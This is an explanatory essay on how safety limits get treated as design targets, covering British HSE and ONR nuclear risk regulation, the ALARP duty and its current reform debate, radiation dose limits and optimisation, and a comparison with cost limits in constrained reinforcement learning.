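# Treating safety limits as targets: why permitted risk gets used up

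## Limits, targets and budgets

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a level of risk that no operator may exceed. Suppose a chemical plant may not expose its nearest neighbour to more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death in any year. One plant poses a risk just under that limit, while another that makes the same product poses a risk of 1 in 1,000,000. An inspector who checks only for compliance has to rate both plants the same, although the first is about a hundred times more likely to kill its nearest neighbour.

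The figure of 1 in 10,000 is a tolerability limit, the level of risk above which an activity is unacceptable whatever its benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. A target is a level that someone aims to reach. People easily confuse the two because each is a single number and designers need a number to work to. Once a firm adopts the limit as its target, its engineers can stop reducing risk as soon as their estimate falls below the limit, and any further precaution looks wasteful. People treat limits as targets in fields as different as nuclear power, radiation protection, car engines and the training of AI agents. British safety regulators have warned against this for more than thirty years. Their critics respond that the pressure to reduce risk further has become excessive.

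### Three regions of risk

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, developed its approach to such limits after the public inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B nuclear power station. In his 1986 report on the inquiry, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power. HSE did so in 1988, revised them as *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), and extended the scheme to all workplace hazards in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001).

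HSE sorts risks into three regions. In the unacceptable region, the operator must reduce the risk or stop, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue, such as a rescue by the emergency services. In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is about as small as the risks people treat as trivial in daily life. The tolerable region lies between these two. HSE sets the boundaries for an individual's yearly risk of death as follows.

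| Boundary | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Between unacceptable and tolerable | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Between tolerable and broadly acceptable | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

HSE uses the word "tolerable" deliberately to express reluctance. In its usage, tolerating a risk means living with it for some benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible, whereas accepting a risk means taking it pretty well as it stands.

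HSE based these figures on risks that people already ran, not on a calculation of the best level of risk. In 1992 it judged that a risk of 1 in 1,000 was about the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. It then set the limit for the public ten times lower, which happened to match the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lowest figure, 1 in 1,000,000, was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, which does not lead people to change how they live.

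When a limit is based on the most dangerous trades, most other trades fall far below it. "These limits rarely bite", HSE remarked in 2001. In 1999/2000 the yearly death rate was 1 in 21,438 in construction, 1 in 14,564 in mining and quarrying and 1 in 388,565 in services, against a limit of 1 in 1,000. These rates are some evidence against a simple claim that industry drifts up to whatever the rules allow, but weaker evidence than they look, because they are averages over whole industries and the limit exists to protect the most exposed groups. A typical office would be far below 1 in 1,000 without any special restraint. HSE had already found the limit too loose a guide for new nuclear stations. In 1992 it kept 1 in 10,000 as the most that any large plant might impose on a member of the public, but adopted 1 in 100,000 as the benchmark for new stations, because designers could broadly achieve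 it.

HSE published the boundaries to explain its own decisions. It called them guidelines for use with common sense, and said that it had not written the 2001 document as guidance for firms. But industry now uses the document widely, according to Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*. Their title uses the word "targets" where HSE had written "limits".

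The rules on hazardous chemicals in force in 2001 separated limits from targets unusually well by using a different kind of number for each. HSE described a maximum exposure limit for substances with no known safe level. Employers could not exceed it, and they also had to reduce exposure as far below it as was reasonably practicable. Where the evidence supported a level with minimal risk to health, the rules used an occupational exposure standard. Employers aimed for that level, and if exposure rose above it, they had to bring it back down as soon as they reasonably could. An employer who treated a maximum exposure limit as a target, and made no effort to reduce exposure further, would have broken the law even while staying under the limit.

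### "Reasonably practicable"

The duty to go below the limit is older than the three regions. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make secure the roof and sides of every travelling road, a passage along which miners move underground. An owner who failed could escape liability only by proving that it was not "reasonably practicable" to avoid the breach, according to *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary by the legal advice charity CASCAIDr. The Court of Appeal explained the phrase in the case itself, in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the amount of risk on one side and, on the other, the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner has to prove a gross disproportion between them, with the risk trivial beside the sacrifice. A precaution is therefore still required when the sacrifice only somewhat outweighs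 the risk, and any doubt counts against the owner.

Parliament used the same idea in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which requires employers to protect their workers and other people "so far as is reasonably practicable" (SFAIRP). Engineers and inspectors more often use the term ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". This is the duty to keep reducing risk until the sacrifice required by a further measure is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. HSE holds that both phrases require the same tests.

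Where a firm puts figures on both sides of the scales, it may refuse a measure only if

cost > F × benefit

where F is the disproportion factor, the number of times by which cost must outweigh benefit. The law supplies no value for F. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now does HSE's former work on nuclear safety, repeats some old suggestions in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the guide it issued to its inspectors in October 2025. They come from John Locke, a former head of HSE, who told the Sizewell B inquiry that the factor might be up to three for workers, about two for the public at low risk, and around ten for the public at higher risk.

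Suppose the two chemical plants from the opening each have 500 neighbours, all at the same risk, and each plant could buy equipment that would halve that risk for twenty years. At the first plant, 0.05 deaths a year are expected among the neighbours, so the equipment would prevent half a death. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, reasoning that an average person would pay about £10 to cut a risk by 1 in 100,000. On that valuation, and without discounting later years, the benefit is £500,000. With a factor of ten, the firm must buy the equipment at any price up to £5 million. At the second plant the benefit is £5,000, and with a factor of two the firm may refuse to pay more than £10,000. The most that a firm must spend is therefore 500 times higher at the first plant, although both plants have the same marks for compliance.

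Real decisions seldom depend on such calculations. Both regulators start from established good practice, and ONR tells inspectors not to accept a cost calculation as the whole argument, or as a reason to reject good practice unless the alternative is at least equivalent. A firm's ability to pay does not count. ONR sums up the test as asking what more the firm could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do it.

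The duty applies in all three regions. ONR treats it as separate from tolerability, so operators must reduce risks to ALARP whatever the size of the risk. A plant can still be unacceptable after its operator has done everything reasonably practicable, and an operator in the broadly acceptable region can be in breach for leaving out a cheap precaution. The regulator's scrutiny varies by region. Below the lower boundary ONR does not usually seek further improvement, although the operator's obligation is the same. ONR's own versions of the two boundaries for nuclear sites, the basic safety level and the basic safety objective, work on this principle. In practice the distinction can be slight. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for sites with major chemical hazards and since withdrawn, assumed that a firm following good practice in the broadly acceptable region need do nothing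 more, which amounts to a disproportion factor of zero, though it added that the firm should at least consider obvious and cheap measures.

In 1992, HSE gave its plainest warning against treating the limit as a target in the tolerable region. It explained that for carcinogens and other serious hazards, the regulator first sets an exposure level that is just tolerable. The law then requires employers to do better, "not just to stick at the level which is regarded as just tolerable".

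How much better is now in dispute. In *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce blamed high costs partly on an overly conservative culture, and argued that the Government, rather than individual regulators, should define what risk is tolerable. Its eighth recommendation was to change the Edwards test. Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health and safety risk* describes the proposal as substantively identical to one the law firm had submitted, which was to ask whether a measure is proportionate, all things considered, and drop the requirement of gross disproportion. This would lower F towards one in the inequality above. In March 2026, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025: Government Response* promised an independent expert panel to review how regulators and industry interpret the tolerability framework. ONR has meanwhile consulted on new assessment principles,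 and the Nuclear Industry Association's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) says the final version is expected in December 2026.

### The cost limit of a trained agent

Researchers who train AI agents write down a limit in a similar form. In reinforcement learning a program, the agent, tries out actions, collects a numerical reward for them and shifts towards behaviour that earns more. Its designers can also count a second quantity, the cost, which goes up whenever something undesirable happens, such as a collision. They then have a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), a decision problem of this form:

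maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing an action in each situation. J_r(π) is the total reward that the policy earns on average and J_c(π) the total cost that it runs up on average. The number d is the cost limit. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and the action, and on nothing earlier.)

A warehouse robot earns reward for each parcel it delivers, under a limit of 25 collisions per thousand hours. If driving faster always means more parcels and more collisions, the best permitted speed is the one that produces exactly 25 collisions. The constraint is then binding, which means the robot could earn more reward if the limit were raised to 30. If the floor is so crowded that driving faster stops increasing deliveries at a speed that produces 10 collisions, the robot settles at that speed. Its slack,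 the difference between the limit and the actual number of collisions, is then 15, and raising the limit would not change its behavior.

The robot gets no more credit for 10 collisions than for 25. Cost determines which policies are permissible, and reward alone decides among them. In effect, the designers have specified the compliance check but left out the duty to reduce risk below the limit, which makes d a risk budget for the agent to use. Whenever more risk brings more reward, the agent will use the whole budget, as a short proof confirms.

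Whether that is a fault depends on what the designers meant by d. If they are indifferent between 10 collisions and 25, slack just means fewer parcels delivered. If they chose 25 as the most they could tolerate, they have expressed a tolerability limit in a form that suits only a budget. They may also want a safety margin, which is slack kept on purpose to allow for error, change and the unforeseen. British nuclear inspectors, for example, required a modern station to withstand any earthquake with a yearly chance of at least 1 in 10,000, and HSE also insisted on spare strength in all major components, so that the station would probably survive something worse.

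### Whether the number can be trusted

The discussion so far has treated the risk figure as if it were the risk itself. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people or algorithms optimise for it. They work to change the number, and the easiest way to do that may not change what it was measuring.

HSE had anticipated the problem. After the inquiry into another nuclear station, Hinkley Point C, Michael Barnes QC suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 on the average risk to a plant's workers. HSE declined to make it a regulatory standard because adding staff who never go near the radiation would lower the average without making anyone safer. In 2001 HSE described a worse tactic, in which an employer could keep each worker's exposure short by periodically dismissing the workers and hiring others, then claim that no individual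 ran much risk. HSE's answer was to assess the risk to a hypothetical person with a fixed pattern of exposure, regardless of who was doing the job.

An estimate can also be wrong without anyone manipulating it. In its 1988 document, HSE put the chance of an uncontrolled release from plant failure at around 1 in 1,000,000 a year, then extended the range to 1 in 100,000 to allow for what it could not quantify at the time. An operator designing exactly to a limit would have had no room for a correction of that size.

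Disputes about limits tend to mix up three separate questions. The first is whether the actor moves up to the limit, which depends on whether taking more risk brings more of what the actor wants. It does for the fast robot but not for the crowded one. The second is whether the measured risk matches the real risk, since a plant may have a tenfold margin on paper and none in fact. The third is whether anything pushes the actor to reduce risk further once it is inside the limit. The 1974 Act does this for British employers, at least where someone enforces it, but nothing does for an agent trained on the bare formula.

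## British nuclear regulation: neither line is a target

HSE's three regions describe a person's yearly risk of death. To judge a reactor design, an inspector needs more specific figures, such as how much radiation a maintenance worker may receive in a normal year, or how likely an accident that kills a hundred people may be. The nuclear regulator gives these in its safety assessment principles, an inspectors' handbook first published in 1979. The current edition, ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), contains nine sets of figures. Each pairs a basic safety level (BSL), the boundary between unacceptable and tolerable risk, with a basic safety objective (BSO), a lower figure at which risk becomes broadly acceptable.

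ONR calls the nine sets "numerical targets", an unfortunate name because it has warned against designing to either the BSL or the BSO. A designer who aims for the BSL may leave out precautions that the law requires. Regulators have warned about this since 1992. A designer who aims for the BSO may pay for precautions beyond what the law requires. This became a political issue in 2025, when the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce blamed it for costly upgrades.

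### Nine pairs of figures

ONR measures routine exposure in millisieverts (mSv), a unit of radiation dose weighted by the harm it does to the body. It measures accident risk as the yearly chance that an accident happens, or that the accident kills a particular person.

| Target | What it covers | BSL | BSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yearly dose to an employee who works with radiation | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
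| 1 | Yearly dose to any other employee on the site | 2 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| 2 | Average yearly dose to a group of employees who work with radiation | 10 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| 3 | Yearly dose to anyone off the site | 1 mSv | 0.02 mSv |
| 4 | Dose to anyone off the site from a fault that the plant must withstand | 1 to 100 mSv, higher for rarer faults | 0.01 mSv |
| 5 | Risk of death from accidents for anyone on the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
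| 6 | Any single accident that would give someone on the site over 2,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 7 | Risk of death from accidents for anyone off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 8 | All accidents at one facility that would give someone off the site over 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 9 | Accidents that kill 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |

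Targets 6 and 8 each cover several bands of dose, and the table gives only the top band of each. The larger the dose, the rarer the accident has to be. At the BSL, an accident that gives someone off the site between 0.1 and 1 mSv may happen as often as once a year. Two of the upper figures, 20 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public, are also legal limits. The others guide inspectors and have no legal force of their own.

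Routine doses and accidents both add to a person's risk, so the regulator had to divide HSE's overall limits between them. For workers the overall limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. ONR assumes a 4 per cent risk of death for every 1,000 mSv, so a worker who receives the full 20 mSv every year runs a yearly risk of 8 in 10,000 from routine exposure. That leaves 2 in 10,000 for accidents. The regulator set the BSL for accidents at half of this, partly because workers' accident risks are hard to estimate.

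At the BSLs for the public, routine exposure brings a yearly risk of 5 in 100,000 and accidents bring another 10 in 100,000. The total of 15 in 100,000 exceeds HSE's limit of 10 in 100,000. ONR accepts the excess because it thinks a site is very unlikely to reach both levels. The BSLs therefore keep the risk within the limit only as long as operators do not treat them as targets. An operator who designed to both would meet them while exposing its nearest neighbours to one and a half times the highest risk that HSE regards as tolerable.

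Target 6 depends on a similar assumption. The regulator first meant it to cover the combined frequency of all accidents that could affect someone on the site, but found that this would be almost ten times stricter than its other guidance, so it applied the figures to each accident separately. It reasoned that few possible accidents threaten any one worker, and that these are unlikely to have the highest permitted frequency and dose. Target 8 has a more secure margin. A facility exactly at the BSL in every dose band would pose a risk of about 2 in 100,000 to a person living just outside the fence, once ONR allows for changes in wind and weather. It would take about five such facilities on one site to reach the BSL for the whole site.

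Operators can sometimes transfer unused allowance from one target to another. If a plant's routine doses are likely to be well below the BSL, ONR may allow a higher accident risk within the same total, provided that the operator justifies dividing the risk this way. In this one respect, ONR treats unused allowance as something an operator might use, although the operator still has to reduce the total risk to ALARP.

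### Meeting the upper figure

The warning against stopping at the upper figure dates from the figure's introduction. Under HSE's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Plants* (1992), a proposed plant had to satisfy the BSLs before the regulator would consider it for a licence. HSE explained that only then did the ALARP principle apply, "to drive the risks from the plant even lower".

Later editions kept the warning but varied its strength. HSE's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2006) said that a plant that met the BSLs might not be ALARP, and that applying ALARP "may drive risks lower". In 2014 ONR wrote that in such cases the designer or operator "must reduce the risks further". ONR's October 2025 guide to ALARP expects the operator of a new plant to have considered other ways to reduce risk after meeting the BSLs, and to adopt them unless it can show they are not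 reasonably practicable. This expectation follows from treating the ALARP duty as separate from tolerability, since no one can tell from a figure for tolerable risk whether a cheap improvement is still available.

Operators still face pressure to reduce risk once they are below the BSL. ONR tells inspectors that the higher the risk, the more a safety measure's cost must outweigh its benefit before the operator can leave it out, and the stronger the operator's argument must be. An operator just below the BSL therefore has almost as hard a case to make as one just above it, and the case gets easier as the risk falls. If inspectors apply this properly, designing to the limit is a poor strategy, because the designer saves money on equipment at first but then has to defend every omission under the most demanding version of the test.

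ONR also publishes assessment guides that explain particular parts of the handbook. One of them, *Fundamental Principles of safety assessment* (2023), tells inspectors that dose limits and risk targets at the level of the BSL are "insufficient in themselves" to ensure the best reasonably practicable protection. The operator has to meet the limit and then optimise below it. "Optimise" here is the international term for much the same duty as ALARP. It does not mean getting the most output from the permitted risk, as the warehouse robot did.

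### From "limit" to "level"

In 1992 BSL stood for "basic safety limit". In 2006 HSE changed "limit" to "level" and stated that the numerical targets were not mandatory, except where a BSL was already a legal limit.

The new word suits the new use of the handbook. HSE had written the 1992 edition mainly for proposed plants, which it could refuse to license. By 2006 much of its assessment work concerned older plants, decommissioning and radioactive waste, and HSE acknowledged that the earlier principles, which focused on design, were not well suited to these. An operator cannot redesign a forty-year-old reprocessing plant from scratch, and shutting it down may leave its radioactive contents in a worse state. An inspector applying an absolute bar to such a plant would have had little guidance on what to do next.

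The 2006 edition let an existing plant keep running above a BSL that was not a legal limit, under certain conditions. The operator first had to search thoroughly for improvements and, if necessary, consider research into new ones. Inspectors were to assume that some reasonably practicable improvement very probably existed. If the search showed that nothing more was practicable in the short term, the operator could carry on, but only with a clear plan to reduce the risk as soon as it reasonably could. Otherwise inspectors had to consider closing the plant or restricting its operations. HSE admitted that the tolerability framework gave inspectors no legal basis for such action, which had to rest on the duty to reduce risks to ALARP.

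A plant can now exceed a BSL and remain lawful, so the upper figure is weaker than it was. An operator could also abuse this by claiming year after year that its plant is about to close and that improvements are not worth the money. ONR now accepts a short remaining life as an argument only if the closing date is irrevocable, typically no more than ten years away, and the risk stays below the BSLs. If the date is not irrevocable, ONR has inspectors assume that the plant will run for at least another ten years when they judge whether an improvement is worth its cost.

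### Improving the figure without improving the plant

An operator whose estimate is slightly above a line can rebuild part of the plant or revise the estimate, and revising the estimate is much cheaper. In 2006 HSE told inspectors not to get drawn into arguments over whether an operator could refine its data to reduce the estimate slightly. ONR repeated the advice in 2014, saying that moving an estimate slightly across a line "does not make an unsafe situation safe, or a safe one unsafe". It added that inspectors should take a pessimistic view of the estimate where a plant only just meets a target.

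Some of the targets make this kind of adjustment harder. Suppose a worker spends a tenth of the working day beside dangerous equipment. Under Target 5, which measures the risk to an individual, the operator can report about a tenth of the risk it would report for someone always there, although the equipment is no less likely to fail. Target 6 measures how often the accident itself happens, and operators normally get no credit for people being elsewhere. ONR says the aim is to make operators prevent accidents at their source before they rely on keeping people away.

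Averaging over time causes a similar problem. If a plant's risk rises tenfold during two weeks of maintenance, its average for the year goes up by only about a third. ONR's draft of its next handbook, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), tells inspectors that an operator cannot justify such a period by averaging alone. It also says that an operator should not change how often it does a job simply to lower the yearly figure, and that inspectors should be wary of an operator that keeps extending a temporary period of higher risk because it has not finished the work.

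Even an honest estimate depends on what the analyst counts. The regulator set the accident targets for an analysis that includes every relevant accident at the plant, so a partial analysis produces a lower total, and ONR tells inspectors to adjust for this. Target 9 shows how hard it can be to choose a good measure. In 1992 HSE limited the frequency of accidents that might release more than a given quantity of radioactive iodine or caesium. It chose the quantities by predicting how many people such a release would kill, but the link between releases and deaths proved unreliable, and at some sites neither substance was the main danger. HSE commissioned research to fix the measure, failed to reach a satisfactory conclusion and in 2006 replaced it with a direct estimate of accidents that kill 100 or more people. The estimate includes only deaths within a hundred years among the population of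 the United Kingdom, so an operator could meet the target without counting deaths in Ireland or France.

No reliable risk figure exists for some parts of a reactor. HSE explained in 1992 that the steel vessel holding the reactor core must fail so rarely that ordinary statistics could not confirm the rate, so inspectors had to rely on engineering judgement. HSE compared its principles to a yardstick, with the risk figures as the numbers marked on it and the engineering principles as the solid stick. In 2014 ONR reported that when operators follow good engineering and management practice, their risks are generally at least tolerable and in many cases broadly acceptable. A low figure is then a sign of good engineering, but it is weaker evidence when a designer has worked backwards from the figure.

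For these reasons, ONR told inspectors in 2023 that "apparent adherence to the quantitative risk criteria" does not by itself show that a plant is acceptably safe.

### The lower figure

Regulators created the lower figure, the BSO, to save their own time. HSE reasoned in 1992 that, beyond some point, inspectors would achieve more elsewhere than by studying a plant further. Once a plant met the BSO, they needed only to check that the estimates were valid. The operator still had to do better than the BSO if that was reasonably practicable, and could stop short of it if reaching it was not.

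On this account, the BSO does not affect what the operator must do. But HSE described it less carefully elsewhere in the same edition. Its summary of the approach ended with a point at which risk was "so small that no further precaution is necessary", which a reader could easily take as permission for the operator to stop too. The word "objective" also suggested a level that every operator should try to reach. From the beginning, then, a designer could find support for reading the same figure in three ways: as the point where inspectors stop asking for further precautions, as the point where operators can stop adding them too, or as a goal.

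In 2014, ONR wrote that it would generally be inappropriate for operators to use BSOs "as design targets", or as proof that they had reached ALARP. But it explained this in an annex, while the main text described the BSOs as benchmarks that reflect modern standards and expectations. The October 2025 guide comes closer to making them a goal. In it, ONR writes that modern standards and technology should make the BSOs achievable, and that achieving them "should be an aim for new facilities", but only where reasonably practicable. That condition preserves the legal position, but a project manager who has to give engineers a number will probably remember the aim rather than the condition.

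Operators have other reasons to work towards the BSO. ONR counts its assessment principles as relevant good practice, its term for the measures that normally bring a risk down to ALARP. Operators may choose another approach, but they may then have to show that it reduces risk as far. In 2006 HSE told inspectors to expect plants normally to use engineered safeguards to meet the BSOs for faults within the design. A firm that heard this from its inspector had little reason to believe that the BSOs were only a guide to how inspectors should spend their time.

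Between the BSL and the BSO, the amount of regulatory scrutiny depends on the level of risk, the size of any shortfall and the quality of the safety case. An operator that reaches the BSO can therefore expect fewer questions and probably a faster decision. On a project where each month of delay is expensive, extra equipment might pay for itself by saving time, even if it makes very little difference to safety.

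The law gives managers a further reason for caution. ONR notes that the defendant in a prosecution has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that a further measure was not reasonably practicable. According to ONR, the law still gave no figure for gross disproportion in October 2025, so the defendant has no official number to cite. Even without pressure from an inspector, many managers would rather waste money on an unnecessary safety system than risk having to defend a refusal in court after an accident.

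### The charge of over-engineering

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce complained in November 2025 that the lower figure, the Basic Safety Objective (BSO), had become a goal and that the effort to reach it drove costly upgrades. The Government took up the complaint in its March 2026 response. The main example was the dose to the public. The BSO is 0.02 mSv a year, while the average person in Britain receives about 2.6 mSv a year from all sources, mostly natural ones. A neighbour of a plant at the BSO would receive less than 1 per cent more radiation than average, and the extra dose is roughly what the average person receives in three days.

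This comparison shows that the extra risk is very small, but whether reducing a dose to 0.02 mSv is worth the money depends on the price. Suppose a new station would give each of 500 neighbours 0.1 mSv a year for sixty years, and further equipment would cut this to 0.02 mSv a year. At the 5 per cent risk of death per 1,000 mSv that ONR assumes for the public, the equipment would prevent about 0.12 deaths over the life of the station. Using HSE's 2001 figure of £1 million for each death prevented, the benefit is £120,000. The equipment would clearly be worth buying at £50,000, but even if the law required the operator to spend up to ten times the benefit, the operator could refuse it at any price above £1.2 million.

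An operator that spent £20 million in this example would have gone far beyond the ALARP duty in order to reach the BSO. That supports the Taskforce's complaint about how people use the figure, but it is a weaker argument for changing the duty. HSE wrote in 1992 that an operator could stop short of the BSO for good reason, and ONR wrote the same in 2014. A reformer could reply that this permission makes little difference if inspectors, lawyers and managers all expect operators to reach the BSO. But if those expectations are the problem, changing how inspectors behave might solve it without changing the test of gross disproportion.

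The BSO of 0.02 mSv corresponds to a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000,000, HSE's boundary for broadly acceptable risk. According to ONR, evidence to the Hinkley Point C inquiry suggested that a new station on an undeveloped site could reach about this level by doing what was reasonably practicable. For sites with several facilities, some of them old, ONR thought that a less demanding level might be more realistic. Defenders of the BSO can fairly say that it describes what good designers could already achieve. However, the evidence dates from about 1990 and concerns one project, so it is of little use for estimating what the last few hundredths of a millisievert would cost at a different site today.

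The figures for workers support the reformers more strongly. Average doses in the nuclear industry fell by more than a factor of three between 1992 and 2004. In 2006 HSE responded by cutting the BSO from 2 mSv to 1 mSv for people who work with radiation, and from 0.5 mSv to 0.1 mSv for other employees. ONR states explicitly that new estimates of risk, which had hardly changed, did not prompt the cuts. An operator that voluntarily reduces its doses therefore helps to tighten the benchmark for its next plant, so the BSO works much like a goal that gets stricter as the industry improves.

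The same fall in doses counts against the idea that nuclear operators simply use up whatever the limit allows. As a group, they were moving away from the upper figure, although an average is a poor guide to the doses of the most exposed workers. Unlike the public BSO, the workers' BSO of 1 mSv a year is based on what operators could achieve, not on the point at which the risk becomes trivial. That dose carries a risk of about 4 in 100,000, forty times the boundary for broadly acceptable risk. To reach that boundary, an operator would have to keep its radiation workers to 0.025 mSv a year, which ONR considers well below what is normally practicable.

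Cautious assumptions can add to the cost without anyone noticing. If an analyst assumes the worst weather, the worst location and the longest exposure, the calculated dose may be far higher than any real neighbour would receive. A designer who has to bring that dose down to the BSO will build in much more protection than the BSO implies. In the 2026 draft, ONR asks inspectors to consider how such assumptions accumulate across a safety case, and to compare best estimates of risk with the framework where possible. This seems to address over-engineering more directly than renaming the figure, although it also removes a hidden safety margin that would matter if the best estimate were wrong.

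Reformers also argue that the ALARP calculation leaves out wider harms. ONR believes that it has no authority to consider national matters such as "the need for decarbonisation" or maintaining the electricity supply. If an expensive upgrade delays a nuclear station and gas plants run for longer as a result, the operator's ALARP calculation does not include the harm from burning the gas. This is a good reason for someone with wider responsibilities to consider the overall effect, as the Taskforce wants the Government to do. HSE itself argued in 1992 that judgements about tolerable risk belonged to the people who had to bear the risks, not to experts alone.

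That last point also gives opponents of the reform their best reply. The people who live beside a nuclear station bear most of the risk, while its electricity goes to the whole country. HSE used the example of a dam, which endangers the people nearby for the benefit of others further away. If the law weighed the two sides equally, a firm could refuse a precaution whenever it cost slightly more than the harm it would prevent, even though the firm saves the money and the neighbours suffer the harm. Requiring gross disproportion gives the neighbours some protection against this. The requirement costs little when the risk is already tiny, as the example of the 500 neighbours shows, and costs most at plants close to the upper figure, where neighbours most need protection.

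ONR already has some ways to limit costs under the present law. It tells inspectors that best practice, unlike good practice, goes beyond what the law requires and that they should not normally consider it. If a developer builds several reactors to the same design, each finished plant can serve as the template for the next. The developer may not need to repeat ALARP arguments that ONR has already accepted, provided the overall risk is low and not too much time has passed. Sizewell C, for which ONR has written a strategy on copying an earlier design, is the obvious test of whether this saves money.

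### A new name for the lower figure

ONR's 2026 draft removes the words that encouraged people to aim for its figures. The "numerical targets" become "risk indicators", and the basic safety objective (BSO) becomes the regulatory focus level (RFL). ONR describes the RFLs as guidance on where inspectors should focus, and adds that they "should not be viewed as targets or objectives". It expects operators to have their own risk measures, which need not match its framework.

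For accidents, the draft keeps the old numbers. The RFL for an individual's risk of death is still 1 in 1,000,000 a year and the BSL is still 1 in 10,000, although a single indicator now covers people on and off the site. The draft does change the instruction to inspectors. In 2014 ONR wrote that they "need not" seek further improvements below the BSO, and in October 2025 it wrote that it would not usually seek them. Under the 2026 draft, inspectors "should not" seek them if the estimate of risk is credible. An inspector who noticed a cheap improvement at a very safe plant could have raised it under the 2014 wording, but raising it under the new wording would go against the guidance.

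The draft is hard to reconcile with the ALARP guide that ONR had issued only months before. In the guide, the lower figure (the BSO) is an aim for new plants where reasonably practicable, but the draft does not make it an aim at all. ONR does not plan to review the guide until January 2029. Unless it revises the guide sooner, inspectors will have one document that supports asking designers about the BSO and another with instructions not to.

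The draft's account of the framework also omits two reminders from the 2014 edition, that a plant can meet the BSLs and still not be ALARP, and that the operator, unlike the inspector, may not simply stop at the lower figure. The legal duty has not changed, and ONR restates it elsewhere in the draft, referring readers to its separate guidance for the details. The October 2025 guide also keeps the statement about the BSLs. But a designer who reads only the chapter on risk will find clear advice against aiming for the lower figure and none as clear against settling just below the upper one.

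The new name may persuade some operators that the law does not require a risk of 1 in 1,000,000, but they will still have their main practical reason for wanting one, because ONR will stop asking questions at the same figure as before and will now hold to that more firmly. A developer with a tight schedule may still decide that reaching the RFL is easier than arguing about why it stopped short. To change this, ONR would have to make it quicker and less risky for an operator to justify a plant whose risk falls between the two figures. That depends on how inspectors handle the first few safety cases under the new edition.

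## Radiation dose limits and the duty to stay well below them

Operators can measure the radiation their workers receive, whereas they can only estimate the risk of a reactor accident. Workers who may receive a significant dose wear dosimeters, small devices that record exposure, so the records show how much of the legal limit workers use. In the United States the average worker with a measurable dose receives about 2 per cent of the limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) credits these low doses largely to the duty to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), the American counterpart of ALARP. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, that would delete ALARA from its regulations and keep the limits.

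### Three principles and an added constraint

British and American rules both draw on the work of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists. ICRP's system has three parts. Justification means that an activity exposing people to radiation must do more good than harm. Dose limits cap the total that one person may receive from all regulated sources. Optimisation means keeping the likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of each dose as low as reasonably achievable, "taking into account economic and societal factors". ICRPaedia's *The System of Radiological Protection is anchored in three fundamental principles* gives ICRP's 2007 wording of this requirement.

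In its simplest form, optimisation means choosing the protective measures that

minimise (cost of protection) + α × (collective dose)

Collective dose is the sum of everyone's individual doses, measured in person-millisieverts (person-mSv), and α is the amount of money worth spending to avoid one person-mSv. For the warehouse robot, collisions only ruled out some speeds. Here every unit of dose counts against an option, even far below the limit, so a planner has a reason to keep reducing the dose until avoiding another person-mSv costs more than α.

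Choosing the option with the smallest collective dose, the sum of everyone's individual doses, can still be unfair to a few people. Suppose a plant can release waste gas through a short chimney, which gives five nearby farmers 0.8 mSv a year each, or through a tall one, which gives 1,000 townspeople 0.01 mSv each. The short chimney has the smaller collective dose, 4 person-mSv against 10, but each farmer would get eighty times as much as each townsperson. Until 1990 ICRP relied on the dose limit to prevent such results. That year it redefined the limit as the level above which risk is unacceptable, which left it too high to protect the farmers. ICRP therefore added dose constraints, which are lower caps on the dose any one person may receive from a single source. Planners discard the options that exceed the constraint and optimise among the rest. A constraint of 0.3 mSv a year would rule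 out the short chimney.

A designer could also adopt a constraint as a target. In a 2016 publication quoted in ICRPaedia, ICRP asked for doses "as low as reasonably achievable below the appropriate dose criteria", meaning the constraint or its equivalent in other situations. The same problem had already arisen with accidents and contaminated land, where authorities used an intervention level, a dose at which they would step in. In slides held by the French nuclear safety authority, ASNR (2006), the presenter asked whether optimisation stopped below that level. ICRP (2007) recommended applying optimisation in a similar way to every kind of exposure.

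The NRC has a dose constraint of 0.1 mSv a year for radioactive releases to the air, a tenth of its public dose limit. To judge whether the constraint was strict enough, the Environmental Protection Agency looked at releases from 412 facilities. Most exposed nobody to more than 0.01 mSv a year, a few came close to 0.1 mSv and none exceeded it. The constraint was hardly binding, and it probably served mainly to stop practice from getting worse.

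### Limits and recorded doses

The yearly limits on whole-body dose are as follows.

| | Workers | Members of the public |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 20 mSv | 1 mSv |
| United States | 50 mSv | 1 mSv |
| ICRP, since 1990 | 20 mSv averaged over five years, and no more than 50 mSv in any one | 1 mSv |

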